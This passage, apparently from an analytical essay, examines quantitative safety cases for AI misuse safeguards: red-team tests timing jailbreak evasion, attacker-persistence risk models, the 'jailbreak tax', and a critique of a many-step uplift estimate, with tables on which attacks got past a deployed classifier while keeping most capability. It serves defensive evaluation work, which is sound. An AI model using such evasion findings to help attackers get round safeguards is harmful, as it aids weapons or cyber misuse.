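| *Q* | Requests an attacker makes per day to the unrestricted assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
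| *E(r)* | Total time spent evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered | Red-team test of the safeguards |

The helpful-only result enters through *p*<sub>pre</sub> and *Q*. The yearly risk in any situation is the number of attempts, times the damage, times the chance of success averaged over how long attackers persist:

$$R = aD \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

The uplift from the safeguarded product is its risk minus the risk with no assistant. (In the paper, the formula for the risk with no assistant contains the curve for the unrestricted one, presumably by mistake, since safeguards that did anything at all would then make the uplift negative.)

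The curve for the safeguarded product comes from shifting the unrestricted one to the right:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and makes three requests a day. With the unrestricted assistant, this takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards for those 60 requests adds 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success.

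To measure *E(r)*, the developer gives a red team a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of the threat. Each member records how many requests they get answered and how long it takes. They can work on the requests in any order, reword them, use anything a real attacker could, and submit answers as often as a rate limit allows. Contractors get a bonus for doing well and lose their place on the team if they do much worse than the others. They may not own shares in the developer.

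Constant account bans would make this test slow and erratic, so the developer doesn't ban anyone. It tells red-team members when it would have banned them and adds the time it would take to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks. The developer also patches its safeguards during the test, either daily or after every three successful requests. With daily patches alone, a red-team member who finds a jailbreak could use it on the whole list of requests before the next update.

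The calculation rests on six assumptions. Only attempts lasting at least two weeks can succeed. A fixed number of attempts take place each year, evenly spread. The attempts are independent. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with the unrestricted assistant. They also aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from extra ones. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of these assumptions are false but think a developer can make all of them conservative, for instance by choosing a high number of useful requests per day.

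Expected harm is the sum of the average harm from each attempt, whether or not the attempts are linked, so the assumption that they are independent matters less than it may appear. The assumption about time is harder to defend. The red-team test gives partial credit for partly useful answers, but after that the harm model treats every loss as a delay. An attacker who gets a subtly wrong answer may instead never notice the error, and the whole project may fail.

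In a hypothetical example, the chance of success with the unrestricted assistant is zero for the first two weeks, then rises by half a percentage point a week. Safeguards triple the time everything takes, so 24 weeks of effort achieve what would take 8 weeks without them.

| Attacker stops after | Share of attackers | Chance with no assistant | Chance with unrestricted assistant | Chance with safeguarded assistant |
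|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 50% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 6 weeks | 40% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 24 weeks | 10% | 1% | 11% | 3% |
| Average | | 0.1% | 2.15% | 0.3% |

The safeguards only tripled the time, but they cut the average chance of success by a factor of seven, because most attackers give up before they succeed. With ten attempts a year, the safeguarded assistant would add 0.02 successful attacks a year to the baseline, or one every 50 years. If attackers were more patient than the experts thought, the same safeguards would reduce the chance of success by much less.

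The result also depends on whether attackers have to spend time on evasion once or repeatedly. In the example, the safeguards make them spend two weeks on evasion for every week of progress. If an attacker could instead find a complete jailbreak in one week and then work unhindered, the average chance of success would be 1.65%, only about a quarter below the unrestricted figure. A developer that reported only the average time per answered request could miss this difference, so the red-team test has to record the whole curve.

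The formula needs one correction. If evasion takes extremely long, the shifted curve can fall below the curve for no assistant, which would mean that attackers kept using a product that slowed them down. A sensible attacker would stop using it, so the developer should never let *p*<sub>post</sub> go below *p*<sub>none</sub>.

### If the safeguards suddenly fail

After release, someone may publish a complete jailbreak that makes the safeguards almost effortless for everyone to evade. Clymer and colleagues simulate this with attackers who start at random times and safeguards that stop working at a chosen moment. For an attacker who is partway through, the simulation finds the point on the unrestricted curve with the same chance of success and continues from there. In the invented example, someone who has spent 24 weeks working against the safeguards has a 3% chance of success, which matches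 8 weeks with the unrestricted assistant. After the jailbreak appears, each further week adds half a percentage point to that chance instead of a sixth of a point.

Risk takes time to rise to the unrestricted level because attackers still have to do the work. In the paper's example run, risk takes three months to cross the limit. The imaginary developer has promised to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month of detecting rising risk, so it acts in time. Both numbers are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month deadline as arbitrary.

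The helpful-only estimate determines how high and how fast the risk is projected to rise. If testers underestimate what the unrestricted model can do, the real margin will be shorter than three months, perhaps shorter than the time the developer needs to respond. The developer also has to notice the jailbreak, so Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working throughout the product's life and to search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as an attacker would.

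This defence fails for harms that take only days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. Their safety case also covers only novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Neither restriction fits the strongest current models well, because cyberattacks can be fast and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is about teams with millions of dollars. The method could be extended to such teams, but the developer would need a red team with comparable skill and money.

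### A target for the share of attempts that succeed

A cruder calculation needs only three numbers. Let *H* be the yearly harm if every attacker had the unrestricted model, and *T* the harm the developer will tolerate, both counted above the harm attackers could do without a jailbreak. Let *t* be the jailbreak tax and *s* the share of attempts in which the attacker gets a complete jailbreak. If harm falls in proportion to the tax, the expected harm is *s*(1 − *t*)*H*. Keeping this at or below *T* requires

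$$s \le \frac{T}{(1-t)H}$$

If *H* is smaller than *T*, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so the risk would be tolerable even if every attempt succeeded. This is the threshold rule again. When *H* is above *T*, the permitted share falls as *H* grows.

The table assumes that the tolerable harm is 1% of the unrestricted harm. It uses the average taxes that Zhu and colleagues measured for their weakest model and for their strongest configuration, and the largest loss that Nikolić and colleagues found for any attack.

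| Jailbreak tax | Share of attempts that may succeed | Share the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 99.00% |
| 7.7% (Opus 4.6, maximum effort) | 1.08% | 98.92% |
| 33.1% (Haiku 4.5) | 1.49% | 98.51% |
| 92% (largest loss in the older study) | 12.5% | 87.5% |

A tax of 7.7% barely changes the target, and even a loss of a third lets the developer relax it by only half a percentage point. An error in *H* can easily matter more. If testers' weak elicitation makes the estimate of *H* 8% too low, the error cancels the benefit of a 7.7% tax. If the true *H* is twice the estimate, the permitted share halves.

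An "attempt" here means a person's whole project, not a single prompt. The two are easy to confuse because developers usually publish block rates for prompts. If each prompt has an independent 1% chance of getting through and the attacker can try 100 of them, the chance that at least one works is 63%. To keep that chance to 1%, the safeguards could let through only about one prompt in 10,000. Monitoring and account bans help by limiting an attacker's tries.

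The formula also assumes that a model that loses a tenth of its test score does a tenth less harm. This fails when a project has many steps and one mistake ruins it, because small losses then compound. Over ten steps, the share of attackers a developer could let through would rise from 1.08% to 2.2% with a 7.7% tax, and would be 56% with a 33.1% tax. A multiple-choice test is not enough evidence to justify letting more than half of all attackers through.

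The assumption can fail in the opposite direction too. An attacker who can check answers and ask again loses some time but may do nearly as much harm in the end, so the effective tax is close to zero whatever the benchmarks show. The same is true if the test is harder than the real task and a weakened model is still good enough for that task. Only the first row of the table avoids the problem, because with no tax the jailbroken model is as good as the unrestricted one, and the relationship between scores and harm doesn't affect the target.

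### Fifty steps

Sharma and colleagues use a similar many-step calculation to argue that their classifiers greatly reduce uplift. They imagine a project in which every step must succeed. An attacker has a 95% chance of completing a step if the model's answer is as detailed as a helpful-only model's, a 50% chance if it has half the detail, and a 5% chance otherwise. Based on the results of the best participant in their bug bounty, they assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets a fully detailed answer at 60% of the steps and a half-detailed one at the other 40%.

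For 50 steps, the attacker with the unrestricted model succeeds with probability

$$0.95^{50} \approx 7.7\%$$

(The match with Opus 4.6's jailbreak tax is a coincidence.) The typical attacker facing the classifiers gets 20 half-detailed answers. Each of these divides the chance of success by 1.9, so the total reduction is

$$1.9^{20} \approx 376{,}000$$

Sharma and colleagues report this as a median reduction of five orders of magnitude. But the median isn't the right figure for expected harm, which depends on the average chance of success. Some attackers are lucky and get far fewer than 20 weak answers, and they account for much of the risk. At each step the average chance is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, so the reduction in the average is

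$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.77}\right)^{50} \approx 36{,}000$$

This is a tenth of the median figure, though still enormous. Nearly all of it comes from the assumption that the steps are independent, so that an attacker who gets through at one step is no more likely to get through at the next. But a complete jailbreak works at nearly every step once it works at all. The paper's main purpose is to defend against such jailbreaks, yet its model of uplift almost rules them out.

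If the answers are instead perfectly linked, 60% of attackers get full detail at every step and the other 40% always get half detail. The first group does as well as it would with the unrestricted model and the second has almost no chance, so the average chance of success falls only from 7.7% to 4.6%.

| Assumption | Chance, unrestricted | Chance, safeguarded | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, median attacker | 7.7% | 1 in 4.9 million | 376,000-fold |
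| Independent steps, average | 7.7% | 1 in 470,000 | 36,000-fold |
| Independent steps, one retry each, average | 88% | 0.47% | 190-fold |
| 1% of attackers have a complete jailbreak, the rest as in the second row | 7.7% | 0.077% | 100-fold |
| Fully linked answers | 7.7% | 4.6% | 1.7-fold |

The fourth row is probably the most useful for setting a target. If one attacker in a hundred has a complete jailbreak, the reduction is about 100-fold, however badly the other 99 do. The formula for *s* gives the same answer when there is no tax. The many-step model adds almost nothing to it because the attackers without a complete jailbreak contribute so little.

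The third row allows the attacker to notice a failed step and retry it once, with the same information and an independent chance of success. This change removes more than 99% of the reduction. Sharma and colleagues mention that people could recover from errors by asking further questions. They list the independence and equal difficulty of the steps among the model's simplifications, and present the calculation as an illustration. Some of their other choices exaggerate the attacker's ability. They took the best of more than a hundred participants, who had feedback on their answers, and used a grading method that often gave too much credit. Still, no plausible correction of those choices would offset the effect of linking the steps.

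The reduction also depends on the number of steps. For a ten-step project, the same calculation with independent steps gives only an eightfold reduction in the average. Without good evidence for the number of steps, a developer could get almost any reduction it wanted by dividing the project into more of them.

### How cautious should the estimate be?

Zhu and colleagues propose that developers set *t* to zero in the formula unless specific tests justify a discount. One objection is that this adds another cautious assumption to many others, and Clymer and colleagues accept that excessive caution has drawbacks.

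Cautious assumptions compound because the inputs are multiplied together. If a developer doubles each of five inputs to be safe, its estimate of the harm is 32 times too high, and a target of 1% becomes about 0.03%. Meeting that target would probably mean blocking many more legitimate users, including the biologists and security researchers whose ordinary questions look most like harmful ones. Anthropic's first prototype classifiers had this problem, refusing 44% of ordinary traffic.

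But ignoring the jailbreak tax is one of the least demanding ways to be cautious. For the strongest configuration tested, it tightens the target from 1.08% to 1.00%. A discount is easier to justify for weak models, because jailbreaks reduce their performance more, but those models are also less likely to be above a danger threshold.

The average tax is the wrong number for this purpose anyway, because attackers choose their jailbreak. What they gain depends on how often it gets past the safeguards and how much capability is left afterwards. Zhu and colleagues measured both, using 25 harmful biology prompts and the classifier that Anthropic had deployed. Multiplying the two gives a rough idea of how much of the unrestricted model's usefulness remains for someone who already has the attack:

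| Attack | Prompts that got past the classifier | Capability lost | Usefulness left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest attack | 92–100% | Less than 5% | At least 87% |
| Nearest competitor, on two of three models | 84% | 10–14% | 72–76% |
| Some elaborate encodings | 52–92% | About a third | 35–61% |

The strongest attack was also among those that reduced the model's capability the least, so a defender can't count on stronger attacks making the model less capable. Zhu and colleagues also found that the versions of this attack which evaded the classifier more thoroughly didn't make the model's answers any worse.

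All the figures in the last column are far above 1%. If the target is 1%, the classifier can't meet it against attackers who have one of these jailbreaks, and a discount of a few percent for lost capability wouldn't change that. The developer would have to rely on few attackers having such a jailbreak, and on monitoring, bans and quick repairs to stop those who do. The test measured only whether a single exchange got past the classifier, so it doesn't show how well the other measures work. Finding the strongest attack takes considerable resources, and presumably many blocked attempts that a developer could notice.

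Long projects provide the best argument against setting the tax to zero. In the preliminary agentic test, jailbreaks reduced the score by 40% on average, which would raise the permitted share from 1% to 1.67%. The share would be 1.02% for the attack that reduced the score least and 4.1% for the one that reduced it most. But the researchers had adapted the attacks poorly, and an attacker would again naturally choose the one with the smallest loss. Until someone repeats the test with better adaptations, 1% is the safer target, and the difference from 1.67% is small compared with the uncertainty in *H*.

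Making the red-team test more realistic is a better way to remove excess caution than subtracting an average jailbreak tax. Clymer and colleagues suggest several changes. The developer could make red-team members work through the requests in the order a real project would need them, whereas the basic version lets them start with the easiest. It could penalise wrong submissions, since a real attacker who acts on bad instructions loses time. It could also estimate how many requests per day are useful at each stage of a project, instead of assuming the maximum throughout. All of these changes require more work from experts on the threat, but they would also produce evidence about how attackers behave, which subtracting an average tax can't provide.
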